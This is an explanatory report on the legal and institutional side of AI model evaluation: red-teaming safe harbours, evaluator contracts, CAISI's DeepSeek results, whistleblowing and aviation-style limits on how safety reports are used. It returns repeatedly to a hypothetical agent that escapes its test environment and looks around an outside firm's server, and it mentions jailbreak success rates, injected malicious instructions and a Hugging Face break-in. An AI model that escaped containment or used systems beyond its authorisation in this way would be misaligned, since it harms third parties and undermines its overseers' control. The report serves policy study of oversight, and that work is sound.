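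Competitors could easily use the published results in advertising, but this would often be misleading. Anthropic ran many of its tests in software it had built for Claude, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly for this reason. Claude also scored the conversations, normally without being told which model it was scoring, but a competitor's model is still an awkward choice of judge. OpenAI replayed some conversations that its human testers had developed against particular models, so those tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

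Both companies warned against precise comparisons, but they also did some promotion. OpenAI wrote in its report that the newly released GPT-5 had improved on several of the problems, and Anthropic made similar claims for Claude Opus 4.1.

The two companies don't appear to have announced a second exchange. Bowman and colleagues expected such coordinated efforts to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because of the organising involved. They thought publishing test materials would scale better, and Anthropic has released several sets. Anyone can use these to test any model without a deal between rivals, but a developer can also train its model to do well on the published tests.

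### What trade-secret law protects

The exercise raised few questions about trade secrets because it involved only released models. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily find it out. How a public model answers a prompt doesn't meet that test. An unreleased model's capabilities may well meet it, and an evaluator's private questions may too.

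In the server case, the evaluator might have received the agent under a confidentiality agreement. If an employee of the evaluator took the transcript to a rival, the developer could sue the employee. It could also sue the rival if the rival used the transcript and knew, or had reason to know, how the employee had got it. Anything the evaluator published with the developer's consent would lose its trade secret protection. A court might doubt whether the agent's remark about breaking the rules was a trade secret, because the developer would mainly be protecting its reputation.

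The Act allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. Distillation through a public interface might still violate the Act, even if it breaches no contract. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could be improper because no person could have collected them by hand. A developer could make the same argument about millions of automated prompts, but it would have a much weaker case against a company that read 50 published transcripts.

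### Competition law and the Frontier Model Forum

Competition law may prevent two developers from sharing secrets, even for the sake of safety. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibit agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition, and exchanging information can be part of such an agreement. If two developers tell each other what their next models can do and when they will release them, each has less reason to hurry or cut its prices. They can much more easily defend sharing a warning about a flaw that affects both companies' AI agents.

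Good intentions don't by themselves make an agreement between competitors lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers were allowed to work together on the cleaning technology. Similarly, two AI developers could probably share findings on how their agents escape from test environments, but if they agreed that neither would build better containment than the other, their agreement would be much like the carmakers'.

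The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, gives large developers a more formal channel. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement that the Forum announced in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws that people could exploit in advanced models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member could use it to warn the others about a way around safeguards that works on several companies' models. The Forum's public description leaves unclear whether a member that receives such a warning may use it only for safety or also to improve its products.

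Members have also used the Forum to counter distillation. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through it to detect Chinese companies' attempts to copy their models. Bloomberg also reported that they were sharing less than they might have because they were unsure what US competition law allowed. The two US competition agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which probably added to their uncertainty. Detecting these attempts serves both the companies' commercial interests and their safety interests, so a competition authority would have some reason to ask which of them the exchange served.

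### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments can also use evaluations to help domestic companies compete. On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek. In his AI Action Plan that summer, the president had told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and its licence for R1 even lets anyone use the outputs to train other models, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers and compared them with four US models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Its main findings were:

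- The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity.
- GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, across 13 benchmarks.
- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely, on average, as the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.
- With a common technique for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
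- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to promote US products. He announced that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation supports the first claim more than the second. It found serious weaknesses in three models from one company, which isn't enough to judge foreign AI in general.

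Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused the government of presenting a political attack as neutral science. CAISI's method could also exaggerate the difference in safeguards. A company that serves a model through its own interface can add filters, but CAISI ran the DeepSeek models without any that DeepSeek might add to its own service. This objection doesn't apply to every comparison, because one of the four US models also had published weights. In the test of political narratives, CAISI looked only for the Chinese government's misleading claims, so the result can't show whether the US models favour their own government in a similar way.

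None of this makes the figures false. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat most of the tests, which outsiders can't do with an unreleased US model. The set-up is also unlikely to explain all of a difference as large as 94% against 8%, and a business choosing a model for its agents would want to know about the difference.

CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but behind the leading US models. The centre doesn't normally publish its voluntary tests of unreleased US models as comparisons with foreign models. A Chinese developer considering giving CAISI early access to a model would have good reason to ask for a promise that officials wouldn't use the results to promote its competitors' products.

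## What protects the people who run evaluations?

Evaluators depend for protection mostly on promises from the companies whose models they test. Developers can agree not to sue evaluators or close their accounts, and some have made such promises. But these promises don't bind prosecutors, injured firms or courts that want the evaluators' files.

In the hypothetical server case, the evaluator had the developer's permission to run the test, but many researchers work without it. They open an ordinary account, try to make a released model misbehave, and publish the results. Researchers call this red teaming because the tester acts as an attacker.

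### What evaluators risk

Losing an account is probably the most common penalty. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. It omits most of the details to protect the researchers. One of its authors, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on a credit card or email address make it hard to open a new account.

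A developer could also sue for breach of contract, because its terms usually forbid getting around safeguards. Evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements may also be held responsible for a leak, even if somebody stole the information from them. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

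The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows prosecutions and private lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. It's unclear whether this covers jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to ignore its safeguards. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher with a valid account could make the same argument about a jailbreak. But the Court left open whether a contract can set the limits of access or only a technical barrier can. In 2024, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to build its copyright case against the company.

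If a test harms an outsider, as in the server case, the evaluator may have to pay. A small non-profit might not survive the lawsuit, even if it won.

An evaluator also has to consider whether a critical report will lose it future work, even if no developer threatens it. METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their August report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They nevertheless stood by their findings.

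### The Copyright Office's decision on AI red teaming

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have one, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote in support of an exemption for AI research.

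In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Office thought the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account or enforcing its terms of service. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

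This reasoning is mildly reassuring about copyright law, because it suggests that Section 1201 isn't the main obstacle to red teaming. But the decision didn't declare red teaming lawful, and researchers still depend on the companies. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### The safe harbours proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues wanted the companies to make one promise about lawsuits and another about accounts. They had compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts, not jailbreaks or harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reasons for enforcing their policies,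 and Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

The survey describes policies as of early 2024, and some have since changed. Its evidence that researchers were holding back comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and is weaker than its evidence about the policies. Everyone in those discussions had chosen to do this kind of work, so, as the authors acknowledge, the sample excludes anyone the risks had deterred altogether.

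Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. In return, researchers would:

- test only the systems the company has listed
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
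- avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or violating anyone's privacy
- stop, report and delete all copies if they come across other people's data.

The company would not be the only judge of good faith. If a dispute reached court, the researcher would have to show that they had followed the rules.

The technical safe harbour covers researchers' accounts. In one version, universities or non-profits would vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and be responsible for any misuse. In the other, the company would vet researchers itself but have to explain its decisions, hear appeals and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. The first version takes control away from the company, but Longpre and colleagues recognise that it may fail if the company picks only friendly partners.

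After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope was still unclear. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for jailbreaks in return for payment, through a programme run with HackerOne. Such programmes give clear permission only to the people the developer chooses.

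### How HackerOne's terms compare

HackerOne has since published standard terms for AI research in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. The table compares these terms with the 2024 proposal and with the contract terms that Charnock and colleagues suggest for evaluators who work inside a developer.

| Question | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection? | Anyone who follows the company's reporting rules | Anyone who tests a covered system in good faith and reports the research while the programme is active | The evaluator who signs the agreement |
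| What is the legal promise? | No lawsuit, and a waiver of conflicting terms | The same, and a promise not to report the researcher | No legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope |
| Are accounts safe? | Reasonable efforts not to penalise them, with appeals | No separate promise | The agreement guarantees access |
| When may findings come out? | Usually after 90 days for details of a flaw | Not addressed | At least quarterly, with narrow redactions |

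HackerOne's promise not to report researchers matters because a company that drops its own lawsuit could otherwise still complain to the police. But the terms leave some useful research unprotected, because researchers must use their findings primarily to promote the safety or security of the AI system or its users. Southen's work on Midjourney might not qualify, because it aimed to help artists whose work the system copied. HackerOne also warns against damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, building a competing product and demanding payment before revealing findings.

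None of the three promises to pay if someone else sues the researcher. Longpre and colleagues write in their abstract of "indemnifying" safety research, which normally means covering another person's losses, but their model commitments don't include this. The company would only make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. HackerOne offers the same help if the researcher asks.

### Could a safe harbour shelter bad testers?

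The main objection to safe harbours is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get working attack code and robs a company with it. Neither public safe harbour would protect him, because he broke their conditions by hiding the flaw and using it to do harm.

Protecting his account is riskier. If the developer sees the suspicious prompts before the robbery but hesitates to suspend him, he has more time to use it. Advance vetting reduces this danger because a university would have to vouch for him first. An appeals process also helps, since the developer could suspend him immediately and restore the account later if he turned out to be a genuine researcher. Longpre and colleagues don't ask developers to promise never to suspend a self-described researcher, which would be much riskier.

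These protections are harder to apply to careless evaluators. In the server case, the evaluator meant no harm but may not have checked the network. HackerOne protects work "carried out in a manner designed to avoid any harm". An evaluator who had planned a closed test could argue that the plan met this standard, and the developer could answer that a competent plan includes checking the connection. Under the 2024 proposal, the developer could point to the duty not to disrupt systems or violate privacy. If the evaluator had an agreement like the one Charnock and colleagues suggest, the outcome would depend on whether an open connection fell outside the agreed methods.

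A good agreement would settle in advance which mistakes end an evaluator's protection. It could protect evaluators who make honest mistakes if they followed a written checklist and reported the problem at once, and withdraw protection from those who ignored a known fault. Protection that ended after any mistake would be of little use to the people who run the most difficult tests.

### Who is not bound by a developer's promise

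The developer can give up its own right to sue over the server test, but that promise doesn't bind the outside firm, which never agreed to it and keeps its claim. HackerOne says explicitly that its terms don't bind third parties and can't authorise research on their systems.

The promise can still help against a prosecutor. If the developer permitted access to its own computers, that access was not unauthorised, which may remove an essential part of a hacking charge. The promise doesn't cover the outside firm's server, because the developer had no right to open it to anyone. To convict the evaluator over the agent's intrusion, prosecutors would also generally have to prove intent, and a misconfigured network isn't proof of that.

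Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", so research into bias or harmful advice may fall outside it. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the department can change it.

People who run some tests need a law to protect them, because a developer can't make those tests legal. Longpre and colleagues point out that deliberately getting a model to produce certain images can be a crime whatever the tester's purpose. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised bodies test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material.

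An agency such as the FTC can also investigate an evaluator that has a safe harbour, or demand its records. The FTC's current investigation covers METR.

### What an embedded evaluator should get in writing

METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can presumably pay lawyers to negotiate with a developer. A graduate student with an ordinary account has to rely on a public safe harbour. Embedded evaluators have more bargaining power, but they also see more secrets, so their contracts need to cover more.

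In a September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator and developer agree on terms before work starts. The evaluator should get access similar to that of the developer's staff who do comparable work, and a way to request more, with reasons given for any refusal. The contract should protect testing within the agreed scope and reporting findings through the agreed process, and should state when that protection ends.

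The authors would let developers redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. They want the evaluator to have the final say on the report and to tell readers whether any redaction affects its conclusions. These conditions go further than past practice. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* without needing approval from the four developers that had given it private information, but it did not mark every place where supporting context had been removed.

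The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the public learned that a review had happened. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but readers could mistake the announcement alone for a good result. The paper does not include the clause in its recommendations.

Some protections for developers restrict evaluators' careers. A cooling-off period would temporarily stop staff from joining a competitor after an assessment, much as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Reuters reported in October that companies were also discussing whether to have their own employees watch embedded evaluators, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Few people can do this work, so such limits could make recruiting harder.

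### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

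Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get employee-like access and publish its results. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware and office space at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was redacted.

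Accounts of the remaining limits on METR's access differ slightly. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a news agency report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, lists similar categories as things Anthropic may redact. The difference matters if someone subpoenas METR, because METR can't be made to hand over information it never saw.

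Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the risk of biological weapons, is at that level for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that needs the developer's money and its approval to publish has little protection against pressure to soften a report.

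OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms vary:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests and plans to give its findings to both the company and the public, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
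- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Critics argue that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's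 pledge.

OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In the meantime, Apollo's right to describe its limits is a safeguard, because readers can at least discount a report if they know what its authors weren't allowed to see. Public debate about both companies' agreements has mostly concerned access and publication, with much less attention to who pays if an embedded evaluator's test damages an outside firm.

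### When someone demands the evaluator's files

A confidentiality agreement can set out what the evaluator does when a subpoena arrives, though it can't stop a valid one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator should seek a protective order and, unless the law forbids it, tell the developer about the demand.

If the injured firm in the server case subpoenaed the evaluator, the notice would give the developer time to object that the transcript contains trade secrets. The evaluator could also object. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the firm must avoid unduly burdening someone it hasn't sued, and a court that orders the evaluator to comply over its objection must protect it from significant expense.

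Many confidentiality agreements require the evaluator to destroy its notes when the work ends, so they need an exception for records the evaluator must legally keep, for example because it expects a lawsuit.

US courts sometimes protect researchers' files from private litigants. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), Microsoft wanted the recordings and notes of two professors who had interviewed employees of its rival Netscape for a book. A federal appeals court refused, partly because Microsoft could question Netscape's employees directly and partly because people would be less willing to talk to researchers if their words might end up in court. An evaluator could make a similar argument if the developer also had the transcript, but it would be much weaker if the evaluator held the only copy.

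Researchers have less protection from criminal investigators. In *United States v. Moloney* (2012), the same court refused to let two researchers block a subpoena for interviews about the conflict in Northern Ireland, although the researchers had promised the interviewees confidentiality. The authorities wanted the interviews for a murder investigation.

### Whistleblowing under a confidentiality agreement

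Confidentiality agreements can't lawfully prevent every disclosure. But many whistleblower laws were written for employees, so they may not protect an embedded evaluator, who works for someone other than the company being evaluated.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees who work on catastrophic safety risks at AI developers. The developer may not stop them from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, or retaliate against them if they do. The danger need not involve a breach of the law. But the protection covers only the developer's employees, so METR's staff at Anthropic would probably not qualify. It also doesn't cover an employee who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator.

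Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo, Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to more people and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. But an employee who wants to report a manager's mistake in confidence is unlikely to approach an evaluator who has to tell the company.

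Other US laws protect evaluators in narrower situations. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an individual may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to it. If the developer in the server case had told investors that all its tests were fully isolated, the evaluator's staff could take the transcript to the SEC. They would have less protection if the test was dangerous but broke no law, or if they went to a journalist.

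The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors and self-employed workers as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. People generally aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach.

Charnock and colleagues want to fill the remaining gaps with contracts that let evaluators report serious safety concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. The confidentiality clauses would make an exception for these reports. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, also called for protection from retaliation in a public letter in September. The contracts would need to name the authorities and describe the concerns they cover. Otherwise, an evaluator who made a report might later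 have to argue about whether the danger had been serious enough.

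## Do limits on use lead to more testing and reporting?

Developers can promise not to sue evaluators, but they have received few promises about how authorities and claimants may use bad test results. Limits on the use of safety reports have worked in aviation, where people filed more of them once they had less reason to fear punishment. Whether limits prevent harm or lead companies to run more tests is much less certain.

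### The arguments for and against limits

Before the hypothetical server test, the developer knows that the FTC might obtain the transcript or a jury might read it. It could cancel the test, tell staff to write less down, or switch to an easier exercise that it expects the agent to pass. Outsiders would have trouble noticing any of this, and good results on the easier exercise might reassure them. If the law limited how others could use the transcript, the developer would have less reason to avoid the hard test. It might then learn, before an agent does serious damage, that its agents try to escape.

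The argument that limits on use lead to more reporting is strongest for near misses. If an agent escapes its test environment, looks around a server and leaves, the developer may be the only one who knows. A regulator gives up little by promising not to punish a company over a report it would otherwise never have received.

But the injured firm in the server case needs the transcript, and it never agreed to give up its evidence so that developers would test more. Regulators would also lose some of their power to deter carelessness, because a developer that expects no penalty for a bad result has less reason to avoid one.

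A developer could also abuse the protection by putting damaging facts in protected records. If an engineer noticed the open connection and recorded it in a protected safety report instead of an email, the firm might never get the best proof that the developer knew about it. NTIA quotes a similar warning from The Future Society, a non-profit, about "liability-washing", in which companies pay for outside audits to escape liability. Few people who sent NTIA comments on AI accountability discussed safe harbours. Some of them doubted that AI companies should have one when their systems cause harm, while a number supported one for researchers.

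Protection for one industry may also lead others to demand it. According to FlightGlobal, some European countries hesitated to protect people who report aviation incidents because other professions would want the same. FlightGlobal suggested limiting the protection to work where safety management is paramount. AI developers could say this describes their work, but so could chemical companies and carmakers.

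Much of the disagreement is about how many tests developers would run without limits on use. Developers already test to find out whether a model works, to satisfy customers and to meet their own safety commitments. Where those reasons are enough, a limit on use takes evidence away from injured people without leading to more testing.

### The developer's choice in numbers

A simple model makes the incentive explicit. A developer that cares only about money runs a test when

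B − c > p × q × L

where B is its benefit from testing, c is the cost of the test, p is the chance of a bad result, q is the chance that someone uses that result against the developer, and L is the loss this would add. The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars. They assume that B = 10, c = 2, p = 0.4 and L = 50.

| Situation | Net benefit of testing | Expected loss | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
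| No limit on use (q = 0.5) | 8 | 10 | No |
| A limit cuts q to 0.1 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| No limit, but an expected penalty of 5 for not testing | 13 | 10 | Yes |

A limit on use and a duty to test can therefore have the same effect, but the duty leaves the evidence available to the injured firm. The limit also doesn't have to cover every case. With these numbers, the developer tests as soon as q falls below 0.4, so the law could still let courts use the results in the worst cases.

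One weakness of a duty to test is that the developer may be able to choose an easy test. Suppose an easy test has the same cost and benefit as the hard one but only a 10% chance of a bad result. With q at 0.5, the developer is 7.5 million better off with the easy test. With q at 0.1, it is only 1.5 million better off, and it might choose the hard test if it would learn a little more from it. A law that requires tests without limiting how the results are used would need to specify which tests.

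The model's biggest omission is deterrence, because it treats p as fixed. Suppose the developer could halve p to 0.2 by spending 2 million on making the agent safer before the test. With q at 0.5, this would reduce the expected loss from 10 million to 5 million, so the developer would make the improvement and run the test, ending up 1 million ahead. With q at 0.1, the improvement would save only 1 million, so the developer would skip it. The limit on use would then make the agent more dangerous without leading to any extra testing.

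The model also leaves out the harm to everyone else, the value of a clean result as a defence in court, and the risk of liability for a danger the developer should have tested for. Bad publicity can hurt a company even if no court may use the result.

The developer decides separately whether to report, after seeing the result. Once it knows the result is bad, p is 1, and with q at 0.5 the expected loss is 25 instead of 10. A developer may therefore need a stronger limit to report a bad result than to run the test.

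### What other industries protect

Existing laws differ a good deal in what they protect and from whom.

| Rule | What it protects | Against what | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish aviation law of 2001 | Reports by pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics | Prosecution, discipline and publication | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse, late reports |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reports by pilots and other aviation workers, and information derived from them | Enforcement by the aviation regulator | Accidents and crimes |
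| US law on accident investigations | NTSB accident reports; unpublished cockpit recordings and transcripts | Use of the reports in damages suits; discovery of the recordings | Investigators' factual reports; recordings that a party needs for a fair trial |
| US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Safety analyses that hospitals send to specialist organisations | Most lawsuits, regulators and disciplinary bodies | Medical records and other original documents; some criminal cases |
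| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Audit Policy | Companies that disclose and correct their own violations | Part of the EPA's penalties | Serious harm, repeat violations, violations found through required monitoring |
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Sharing of technical data about cyber threats | Lawsuits over the sharing, some regulatory uses, public-records requests | Some criminal investigations; sharing that breaks the Act's rules |

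### Denmark's change to air-safety reporting

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what was in its safety reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007).

Denmark's parliament changed the law, and the new system began in August 2001. Denmark described it to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Aviation workers must report events that may have affected safety but didn't cause an accident. The authorities may not disclose the reports or prosecute people based on what they reported. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that people can be punished for failing to report or for breaking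 a reporter's confidentiality. Reporters get immunity only if they file within 72 hours. Their employers can still retrain them or take them off duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment.

In the first year, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation-safety specialists. Most of the new reports concerned less serious events. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. That roughly threefold rise is probably a better guide to how many serious events had gone unreported than the 65-fold rise in all reports.

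Pilots' reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%. The increase lasted, as the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and still received about 3,700 a year on average up to March 2007.

The immunity may not explain all of the increase in reporting. Parliament made reporting compulsory in the same law, and the air traffic company, Naviair, briefed its controllers at length and set up a new department to investigate their reports. In terms of the model, Denmark lowered q and added a penalty for not reporting, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

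In 2000, Dutch police prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off in poor visibility because another aircraft was on the runway. The Dutch air traffic agency said that controllers' incident reports then fell by half, according to FlightGlobal. An official at Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, said there was no sign of a similar fall across the continent.

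People who file reports also need to trust the exceptions to limits on use. New Zealand's aviation regulator could not use compulsory reports to prosecute people unless they had supplied false information or caused "unnecessary danger". It tried to act only against recklessness, but the country's aviation law also made carelessness an offence. According to GAIN Working Group E, the regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report.

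### Did more reports make flying safer?

The Danish reports did help the regulator find a problem. They showed many cases of aircraft or vehicles at risk of entering a runway by mistake. The regulator started a safety campaign in autumn 2002 and found that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at a single airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives the number of such incidents in Danish private aviation:

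| Year | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway incursions | 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The rise in 2003 may only mean that more people were reporting. The later fall is more encouraging because the total number of reports stayed high. But Denmark had no comparison group, and private pilots especially may have become less willing to report. Even if the fall was real, the campaign was the immediate cause, and the reports helped the regulator decide where to direct it.

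A simple count of reports can mislead. In Europe, reported runway incursions rose from 550 in 2004 to 611 in 2005. Eurocontrol thought people had become better at reporting them, and said the most dangerous kind was becoming rarer, according to Learmount, an aviation journalist. In another case, an independent study for Eurocontrol found that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting, according to FlightGlobal. Safety can evidently improve without more reports, so a rise in reports is at best indirect evidence that fewer people will get hurt.

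AI regulators would face the same difficulty. If developers reported 15 escapes one year and 980 the next, the public might reasonably be alarmed, even if agents were escaping no more often than before.

### Accidents and cockpit recordings in the United States

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes the reporter's name before passing on a report. The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. It can still prove the violation from other evidence, such as radar data, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule by accident, reported it within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years.

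The system excludes accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI would probably protect the developer in the server case if the agent only looked around, but not if it destroyed the firm's data. It would also be unlikely to cover a successful attack like the one on Hugging Face. This limit is sensible because injured people mostly need evidence about the events that injured them, while authorities have the most trouble discovering near misses.

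A different law, published by govinfo as *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, generally prevents people suing over crashes from obtaining cockpit recordings, or the parts of transcripts that the NTSB has not published. A judge can order disclosure if a party needs the material for a fair trial, but must restrict its use to that case. The law also bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. The NTSB applies this bar only to reports containing its own conclusions about the cause, so claimants can still use its investigators' factual reports.

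Some dispute that the secrecy helps. In January 2000 the NTSB's chairman criticised a television programme for broadcasting cockpit audio from a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder*, an article on an aviation-law site, argues in response that the tape showed how badly the crew had broken basic rules and that keeping such tapes private makes flying less safe.

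These rules are weak evidence that limits on use produce more records, because airliners have to carry recorders anyway. But they show that a government can both require a record and limit its use. An AI law could require developers to keep transcripts of dangerous tests and let courts see them only when a case can't be decided fairly without them.

Another part of the code on govinfo requires the NTSB to withhold safety information that people give it voluntarily, outside an accident investigation, if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage others from providing such information.

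### The hospital safety privilege

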